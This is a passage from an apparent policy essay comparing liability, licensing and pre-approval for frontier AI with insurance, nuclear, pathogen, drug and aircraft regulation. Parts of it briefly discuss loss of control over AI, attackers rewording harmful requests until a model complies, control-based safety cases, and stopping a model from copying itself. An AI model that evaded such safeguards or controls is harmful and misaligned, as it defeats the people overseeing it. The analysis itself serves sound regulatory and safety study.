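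Compulsory insurance could solve the problem in principle. An insurer covering the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion a year, and it should charge far less if the firm took the precaution. The saving would easily exceed the precaution's $300 million cost. But if the law required only $10 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss from the disaster would be $10 million a year, and it would have little reason to reward a precaution that cost thirty times as much.

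The Common Dreams article proposes requiring a federal licence before a frontier developer could sell shares to the public, with insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". It also suggests making executives and directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care. Personal liability wouldn't raise much money for victims, but the threat of prison doesn't depend on the company's assets. Prosecutors would still have to prove carelessness, which again raises the question of what counts as reasonable care.

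### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, released optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

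Insurers have withdrawn less than those filings suggest. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of the exclusions as limited, and AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use them, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Insurers also risk losing customers if they impose exclusions. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to switch if their insurer imposed AI exclusions.

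Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and some policies exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

Insurers worry more about a failure that causes many claims at once than about a single large claim. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a faulty model that many businesses relied on.

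These decisions are good evidence that insurers can't yet price the largest risks. Anthropic warned in its registration statement for investors, quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The decisions are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

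Available insurance covers far less than the $1 billion in the state laws. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Such policies may still improve safety, because insurers often run simulations to measure how often a model makes mistakes before agreeing to cover it, but these tests are better suited to frequent errors than to rare disasters.

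Some industry officials want the government to cover losses above what insurers will pay. This would help victims, but if developers paid nothing for the guarantee, it would be a larger subsidy than the one for nuclear power, because reactor owners must first buy insurance and contribute to a pool.

### The harms liability can govern

Liability works well for harms that a victim can trace to a company with enough money to pay, such as those caused by a defamatory chatbot answer or a faulty medical tool. It can also work for some events that American AI laws call catastrophic. If a leading developer's agent did $2 billion of damage to a hospital network and left clear records, the developer could pay, and that prospect would encourage it to take care. If a small start-up's agent did the same damage, the hospitals would recover almost nothing unless the start-up was insured.

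Liability after the fact is a poor way to govern an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that damages much of the economy, or a permanent loss of control over AI. The pandemic might be impossible to trace, and the damages from the cyberattack could be more than any developer could pay. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no working court to hear the case. Governments that want to prevent these harms need rules that apply before they happen.

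Liability is still useful alongside those rules. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell finds that regulators make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, while firms take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Using both is therefore generally better than using either alone. For frontier AI, a regulator could require basic precautions against the worst outcomes and leave developers liable even if they comply. A developer that knew of a danger the regulator had missed would still have a financial reason to deal with it.

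## Licensing the people who run a dangerous activity

A regulator that wants companies to take precautions before any harm happens must know which companies need them and be able to stop any that refuse. Licensing makes both possible, because nobody may carry on the activity without official permission and the regulator can withdraw that permission.

A licence gives somebody permission to do something, whereas pre-approval gives permission for a product. Registration is weaker because it only notifies the government that something exists, as when an owner registers a car, and doesn't grant permission.

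### How the United States licenses a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally licenses a power reactor in two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit. It submits a preliminary safety analysis, evidence of its finances and technical skill, and a study of site hazards such as earthquakes and floods. The commission's staff question the company, an independent committee of experts reviews the safety analysis, and a panel holds a public hearing. The permit lets the company build the reactor but not run it.

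When construction is nearly finished, the company applies for an operating licence, with a final safety analysis and emergency plans. The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the commission can renew it for 20 years at a time. The people at the controls also need licences, which they get by passing a written exam and a practical test.

At both steps the applicant has to provide "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator denies the application. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the design.

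The NRC can also fine the company that runs a plant or suspend its licence, and it has inspectors working full-time at every plant. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. A court could not have awarded damages, because nobody had been hurt.

The two-step process can leave investors paying for a plant that never runs. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion, but the county and state refused to take part in evacuation planning. By the time the NRC granted a full licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never operated commercially. That year the NRC introduced a combined licence, which covers construction and operation in one decision. A company with this licence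 still has to pass specified inspections and tests before it loads fuel.

### What the licences achieved and what they cost

No accident at an American nuclear power plant has released enough radiation to cause a known death among the public. Licensing is probably part of the reason, since American regulators have required large water-cooled plants to have a full containment building, which the Soviet reactors at Chernobyl lacked.

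American power reactors have not yet run long enough for their record alone to show how rare a disaster is. They have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a major release. With 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only a rate higher than about one major release per 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the present 94 reactors would have a major release about every 16 years. Confidence that the true rate is far lower has to come from engineering analysis.

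Licensing is slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing to apply for approval of its first design, though much of that paid for engineering that a careful company would have needed anyway. The commission then took more than three years to finish the safety review.

Licensing can also be blamed for delays that have other causes. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion in total, over twice the original estimate. Licensing took about four of those sixteen years. Unfinished designs, construction errors and the bankruptcy of the main contractor caused much of the later delay, although getting changes approved during construction also added work.

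### Deadlines and a rule for new designs

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running. The commission's staff showed they can work at that speed in December 2025, when they finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27.

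In 2026, the commission also completed Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. The older rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company planning to use liquid sodium or gas had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for its design. Part 53 relies more on safety outcomes and lets the applicant show by analysis how its design achieves them.

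Part 53 seems a clear improvement because it drops irrelevant requirements but keeps the burden of proof on the applicant. The deadlines are harder to judge, because the risk depends on whether officials would refuse an application whose safety is still in doubt after 18 months or feel they had to approve it. Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025 without giving a cause, which makes it harder to trust that the others could refuse an important project.

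### Pathogens, people and places

A pathogen is easier to hide than a reactor because a researcher can carry it in a pocket. In 1995 a man in Ohio with no legitimate need for plague bacteria bought some by mail. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it extended the rules to possession and use.

The Federal Select Agent Program now covers several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe it as a requirement to register with the government, which is also the official term. It works as a licence, however, because a laboratory may not have the material until officials approve it. Approval depends on three things:

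- **The people.** The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes some groups, such as people convicted of serious crimes.
- **The place.** Inspectors check the laboratory's safety and security before they approve it, and the laboratory has to renew its registration at least every three years.
- **The material.** The registration lists the agents the laboratory may hold, and it needs permission to transfer them.

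The government does withdraw this permission. In 2007 it suspended all such work at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis in the laboratory. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

But approval does not prevent mistakes or guarantee good intentions. In 2015, investigators found that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing the samples were dead. The samples reached nearly 200 laboratories, though nobody fell ill. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from an Army scientist with authorised access to the bacteria. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove the case.

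The programme also depends on a list, and a harmless virus that a researcher has made dangerous may not be on it. The government has tried to cover such experiments mainly through conditions on research grants. A policy due to take effect on 6 May 2025 would have required closer review of federally funded experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. On 5 May, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

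In his order, Trump also asked for a plan to cover privately funded research and acknowledged that this might need new legislation. A private laboratory that modifies an unlisted virus may need no federal permission. This is a large gap, and rules tied to federal funding would leave a similar one for AI developers, who depend on private money.

### What an AI licence would attach to

Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early proposal for AI licensing in 2023. They suggested that a developer might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. They wanted to reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

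They consider a licence for development mainly because of the risks of theft and internal use before release. The licence could require protection against theft, records of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They compare it to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before anyone may test them.

The more recent proposals differ in what they license. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that beats humans in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on advanced AI, which its summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would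 then need a charter from the department (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The charter is a licence for the developer. The bill would also require pre-approval for deploying each advanced model, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company could lose its authorisation, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department would have complete access to developers' physical and digital infrastructure and could change the definition of "advanced". The department could also ban individual employees from the industry for ten years.

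*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time. Democrats then won a majority in the November elections, but Wilkins writes that it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Other federal measures avoid licensing developers. The FRONTIER Act would instead license the verifiers who check them, and Trump's Executive Order 14409 excludes mandatory licensing.

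The campaign group ControlAI wants three separate licences, which it sets out in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*:

- A training licence for a model above 10²⁵ operations. The applicant would submit plans for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
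- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they don't make it significantly more capable.

The data-centre threshold is low. A leading AI chip from 2022 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100 of them would reach the threshold, and some universities own that many. Even at full speed, a data centre of that size would need more than three years to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. The application licence would cover far more companies. A regulator that tried to enforce all three licences would spend much of its time on businesses that pose little danger.

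Governments can also require licences for the chips themselves. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require a licence to export certain chips or transfer them within a foreign country. Such a licence controls who gets the chips but not how safely the recipients use them.

### From notice to permission

A government does not have to start with a full licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how rules for large training runs could become stricter as AI became more dangerous:

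1. The developer tells the government before it starts a large run.
2. The developer also has to assess the risks before training. It might submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Outside assessors could comment on it.
3. The developer has to wait for the regulator's approval, and the run does not go ahead if the regulator still has serious doubts.

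The first stage is a form of registration. The second requires more work from the developer but still doesn't require permission, so a company could submit a weak assessment and start training the next day unless the law gave someone the power to object. Only the third stage puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Belfield would tighten three other duties in the same way. Developers would first describe their security and later meet a set standard. Large data centres would first report that they exist and later accept audits. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests, and later a regulator could block a model's release after independent tests.

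The United States has moved backwards on this path since Belfield wrote. By December 2026, no federal law had replaced the reporting rule in President Biden's revoked order. California requires risk assessments of internal use but does not require permission to train a model. The EU requires notification and risk assessment for the largest models, which is closer to Belfield's second stage.

The middle stages are useful even if a government never goes further. They would show officials what a good risk assessment looks like, which officials would need to know before they could fairly refuse anyone permission. But a government might stop at the second stage and treat documents as proof of safety.

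### Does frontier AI suit licensing?

The case for licensing frontier AI depends on four premises, in addition to the claim that the technology could be catastrophic:

1. Only a few organisations can carry on the activity.
2. They need an input that the government can see.
3. A competent regulator can judge them.
4. Everyone knows what standard an applicant has to meet.

If all four are true, licensing can stop unsafe developers without burdening many others.

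#### Few actors

Belfield expects that regulators will need to watch only 5 to 10 of the largest companies, because training is so costly. He thought it could require a data centre using 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as a city of a million people uses.

Licensing assumes that there are few enough developers for an agency to supervise. This is mostly true of the largest training runs, but not of every dangerous model. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A regulator could lower the threshold to include such models, but the number of licence holders would then grow quickly. The select agent programme shows that an agency can supervise a few hundred laboratories, so having more than ten developers doesn't by itself rule out licensing. The assumption would be false if thousands of companies could train a dangerous model.

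#### A visible input

Large data centres are easy to find. Belfield also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that suppliers control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

A data centre's activity is harder to see. Belfield describes a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle and check whether they return a solution in time. A chip that doesn't may be busy with an unreported training run. This protects trade secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. But the chip could also be running a model to answer customers' questions, so the auditor would need other evidence to distinguish that from training.

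Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less persuasive if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread training across many smaller sites. Better algorithms have already reduced that need to some extent. The plan's premise, that training requires a lot of computing power in large sites, is true for companies at the frontier but less reliable for those a year or two behind.

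#### A competent regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more than 2,000 employees and decades of experience. The United States has no comparable agency for AI, and American experts who could judge a frontier model can usually earn far more at the companies they would regulate.

Speed is an even bigger problem, because the 18 months that reformers want for licensing a reactor would be far too long for an AI model. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a new model could take over the institute's simulated network from start to finish. Another leading model, released only about two months earlier, could not do so in earlier tests. Mark and Scher (2025) also worry in *Governing AI R&D* that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

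This is a reason to license the developer instead of each training run. An agency could spend six months examining a company's security, staff and internal controls, and that work would still be useful after the company built its next model. The agency would need separate, faster rules for the models.

#### A known standard

Parts of a standard exist. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from the NRC's requirement for features that prevent accidents. For AI, these could include keeping a system off the internet and preventing it from copying itself elsewhere.

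Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model will stay under human control, so a regulator that demanded proof would have to refuse every applicant. Accepting a plausible argument instead would give the public false confidence.

Supporters can reply that nuclear regulators also started without complete standards. The NRC's predecessor licensed commercial reactors in the 1950s but did not adopt its general design criteria until 1971. This is a fair point, but early regulators could reduce the danger by keeping reactors small or far from cities, and an AI model released online cannot be kept at a distance from people. For now, the premise supports licences that require good security, incident reports and competent management, but gives much weaker support to licences meant to certify a model as safe.

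### Objections and replies

#### Protection for incumbents

A licence costs a large company a smaller share of its budget than it costs a small one. If it required $50 million a year of security work and staff, a company with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.5 percent of it, while one with a budget of $200 million would spend a quarter. Established companies might therefore welcome a rule that keeps out competitors.

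Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an article also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, accept that such rules may concentrate the market. They recommend subsidies for smaller developers and stronger use of competition law, and add that the high cost of training already limits the market to a handful of companies. The last point is convincing for a licence that covers only the largest training runs, but not for ControlAI's data-centre licence, which would cover organisations that have never tried to compete with OpenAI.

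#### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency begins to serve the industry it oversees. Until the mid-1970s, one federal commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate these tasks, but this didn't fully solve the problem.

In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks. The commission let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

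AI licensing would face the same risk, and it would probably be worse because the agency would depend on companies for information and staff. Several contributors to the 2023 proposal worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is a reason to check who would benefit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Officials could also use licences to punish a company that had offended the president.

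Independent review and publication can help limit capture. At Davis-Besse, the inspector general, who worked separately from the staff who had made the decision, published the finding. An AI law could require the same independence, published reasons for each decision and a right to appeal. These measures would make capture easier to detect, although at Davis-Besse the finding came only after the public had been exposed to the risk.

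#### The American constitution

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", or stopping speech before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, argued that the export licence it required prevented him from publishing and teaching his work. A district court agreed that his code was a form of speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open.

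Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, because the weights are instructions for a machine and communicate nothing to a human reader. They expect courts to allow an approval system for models if it has proper legal safeguards. A system for classifying AI research as secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

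A 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship should worry supporters of licensing. The Court held that the censor had to go to court promptly and prove its case. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the government rather than the developer would bear the burden of proof, and licensing would lose its most important feature. A licensing law would be safer from this challenge if it considered only a model's dangerous abilities and security, and ignored the opinions the model expresses.

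Congress would also have to pass that law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic and political importance, so a president could not create a general licence for AI developers by reading an old statute broadly.

#### Developers abroad

An American licence cannot stop a company in China from training a model, but it could bind a foreign company that sold access to American customers. The threat of losing access to chips might also influence countries that depend on American technology. These measures work best against companies that want to do business openly.

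A wider system would need rivals to agree. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. The United States and China don't yet share such a view of AI. A domestic licence could still help, because American companies train many of the most capable models, and thieves or careless staff at one of them could cause a disaster whatever China does.

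#### Open weights

A regulator can close a reactor or order a laboratory to destroy its samples, but once a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing its licence does not remove the copies. To work, licensing therefore has to require developers to get permission before they publish weights and to keep the weights secure until then.

The select agent programme would be a useful guide for regulating a dangerous AI model before its weights are released. A regulator could check everyone with access to the weights, inspect the places that hold them and require permission to transfer them. After release, ControlAI's application licence would in theory cover people who modify the model, but someone who does this at home for a criminal purpose will not apply for a licence.

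## Pre-approval of individual products

A licence can show that a developer is competent, but competent developers sometimes build dangerous models. Pre-approval checks each model before its release.

People who want pre-approval for AI often use drug approval as their model. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, urged Congress to create a regime for AI like the one for drugs. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) examines how well that would work. Others prefer to copy aircraft certification.

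### How a medicine gets approved

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in five steps:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people, and may begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days.
2. In Phase I, between 20 and 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find out which doses are toxic.
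3. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives the first real evidence of whether it works.
4. In Phase III, researchers usually assign several hundred to several thousand patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment.
5. The company sends the FDA all its data. The agency's staff check the analysis and approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

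Before the final trials, the company has to name a use for the drug and an endpoint, the outcome used to judge success. For a heart drug, the use might be treating adults who have already had one heart attack, and the endpoint the number who have another within five years. The FDA can then base its decision on that number. It approves the drug only for the named use, although doctors may prescribe it for other uses.

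Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, calls this combination of compulsory experiments and a veto "approval regulation". He points out that drug companies earn most from their newest products. Even a very profitable company will therefore soon need another approval, which gives it reason to keep the regulator's trust.

The thalidomide case shows why the burden of proof matters. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey had held the drug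 back without knowing about the defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for approval and also to prove that their drugs worked.

The FDA is less successful at getting evidence after approval. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed only 26.

### How an aircraft gets certified

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate and its manufacture with a production certificate, as Mark and Scher explain. A manufacturer first agrees with the agency which safety rules apply. Its engineers then list every function of the aircraft, such as steering or braking, and work out what would happen if it failed. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be:

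| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, or minor injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure of 1 in 1 billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, so they allowed each type of failure at most once per billion hours.

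The manufacturer uses calculations, laboratory tests and flight tests to show that it has met the targets. Software has its own standard, DO-178. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), DO-178 requires engineers to keep a traceable record of the software's whole development and to show that the software will do its job under all foreseeable conditions.

### Why nobody tests for one failure in a billion

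Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
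|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

If the testers see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Even a large drug trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 patients take it, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will develop it. To show through flight testing alone that an aircraft is safe enough to approve, the manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take a thousand planes flying day and night more than 340 years.

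Engineers solve this problem by testing the parts and calculating the failure rate of the whole system from the results. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can show this for each computer with about 300,000 hours of laboratory testing, spread over many copies. If the computers fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the target.

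The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two computers fail independently. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as a shared software error, the aircraft will lose both about once in 100 million hours. That is ten times as often as the target allows, and 300,000 hours of testing would probably not reveal it. Manufacturers therefore often use different hardware or software in the backup system and look for anything the two systems have in common.

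### How delegation failed on the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few specialists to check every calculation, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. When the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the first design, MCAS required two kinds of measurement to activate and could move the tail only slightly. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, allowed it to move the tail about four times as far and let a single sensor trigger it.

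Boeing's engineers had classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", because they assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. If they had classed it as "catastrophic", the rules would not have let the system depend on one sensor. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing nearly nine tenths of the plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules. FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

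In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, during a Lion Air flight. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for similar reasons, killing 157.

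Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim is narrow because it doesn't cover software that correctly follows a dangerous specification. The MCAS flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX worked as Boeing had specified, but the specification relied on a bad assumption about how pilots would react, and checking software against its requirements can't make up for that.

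Delegation was only part of the problem with the MAX. The FAA has delegated work for decades, during which flying has become far safer. On the MAX, Boeing made the crucial assumption and also did most of the checking, and the FAA didn't know enough about a late change to question it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and to check the most important assumptions itself before delegating.

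AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, so an authority that relied on their results could be misled in the same way.

### Testing an AI model three million times

In some respects, an AI model is easier to test than an aircraft or a drug. Every copy is identical, testers can run thousands at once, and a failure in a sealed computer system need not hurt anyone. If an automated test costs one cent, 3 million tests cost $30,000. If experts have to judge the answers, the cost is much higher, because 3 million answers at ten minutes each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of work for one person.

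A failure rate of one in a million might still be too high. At that rate, a model that receives a billion requests a day will fail 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for making a pathogen.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three million small variations on 1,000 questions provide much less information than 3 million different questions. But small variations can still change a model's response. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in wording or format. A determined attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to what they can get.

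Levy and Perl propose that a public authority choose an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Testers would then make random changes to a system's inputs, measure how close each one comes to causing an error, and estimate from this how often errors would happen. This needs far fewer trials than waiting for failures. In one comparison on small networks used to avoid aircraft collisions, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent.

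The method is promising for a system with one job, such as automatic braking, Levy and Perl's test case. It is much less useful for the dangers that the new AI laws address. It deliberately excludes malicious attacks, and it assumes that a certain measurement follows a bell curve, an assumption that is hardest to check for the rarest failures. Still, Levy and Perl are right that a regulator should say what failure rate it will accept before it tests anything.

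### Where drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Approval works best when a regulator can see who is developing a product and what the experiments show. Drug regulators have a manageable number of companies to watch, and a large trial is hard to run in secret. Carpenter thinks frontier AI could come to resemble this because there are few developers and their computing power is visible, which might also make licensing workable. An AI company that needed a new approval every few months would also have reason, like a drug company, to stay on good terms with the regulator.

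Carpenter finds an AI product harder to define than a drug. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. But people can cheaply alter an AI model, for example by training a small set of extra numbers that changes how it behaves. Requiring approval for each variant would give the authority too many to examine properly, while exempting variants could let a dangerous one escape review.

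Carpenter suggests a standard set of tests that authorities could adapt to new variants. Developers also update their own models frequently. If a company released an update every two weeks and each review took 30 days, it would have two more updates ready before the first review ended. An authority could require a new review only after a major change, such as more training or access to new tools. But someone would have to judge which changes are major, and the MCAS changes seemed minor to many of the people involved.

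A frontier model also has no single use. The FDA can accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill, because it knows what each drug is for. A regulator could not add up the benefits of everything people do with an AI model, so it would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the model helps untrained people make a biological weapon.

Even that narrower question needs an endpoint to measure. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Carpenter says medicine took a century or more to build this knowledge. For AI, he recommends the kind of scenario-building that he and his colleagues later proposed in *Dark Speculation*, but warns against choosing the strictest rules just because somebody can describe a horrific outcome. Tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network have improved the endpoints for cyberattacks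 since he wrote in 2024, but there is no comparable measure for loss of control.

The timing of the review is another problem. Carpenter notes that a drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf and is unlikely to hurt anyone. But an AI model may do harm during testing, and thieves can still steal it if it fails. An authority would therefore need an earlier checkpoint, before the company gave a model internet access or used it widely in its own research.

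Carpenter considers the reply that testing an AI model is more like testing a bank than testing a drug. Financial regulators use stress tests, which put one institution through a few extreme scenarios and don't need large samples of identical products. Attempts to break a model's safeguards resemble stress tests more than drug tests. But Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a financial product can be released, so an AI authority would have to decide what counts as passing.

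He does not conclude that approval is impossible. Like Belfield, he thinks a government could begin with lighter rules, such as registration, and tighten them later. He acknowledges that the most severe harms could leave a society unable to apply what it had learned.

### Whether a safety case could replace three million tests

A safety case might let AI developers combine testing with analysis, as aircraft manufacturers do. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the operator states a claim, such as "workers can escape from any likely fire", divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A regulator can then challenge the weakest part of the argument.

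In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments an AI developer could use to show that a model is safe. The simplest is inability, which means that the model can't do serious harm even if it tries. Another is control, which means that outside safeguards would stop the model if it tried. A developer might also argue that the model is trustworthy and would not cause harm even if it could.

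Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities works well for weak models. If testers give a model good tools, a large budget and extra training, and it still can't get through the first steps of a network attack, it probably can't take over a bank. This argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI can hardly argue that GPT-6 Astra is incapable of cyberattacks, because the company has classed the model as "Critical".

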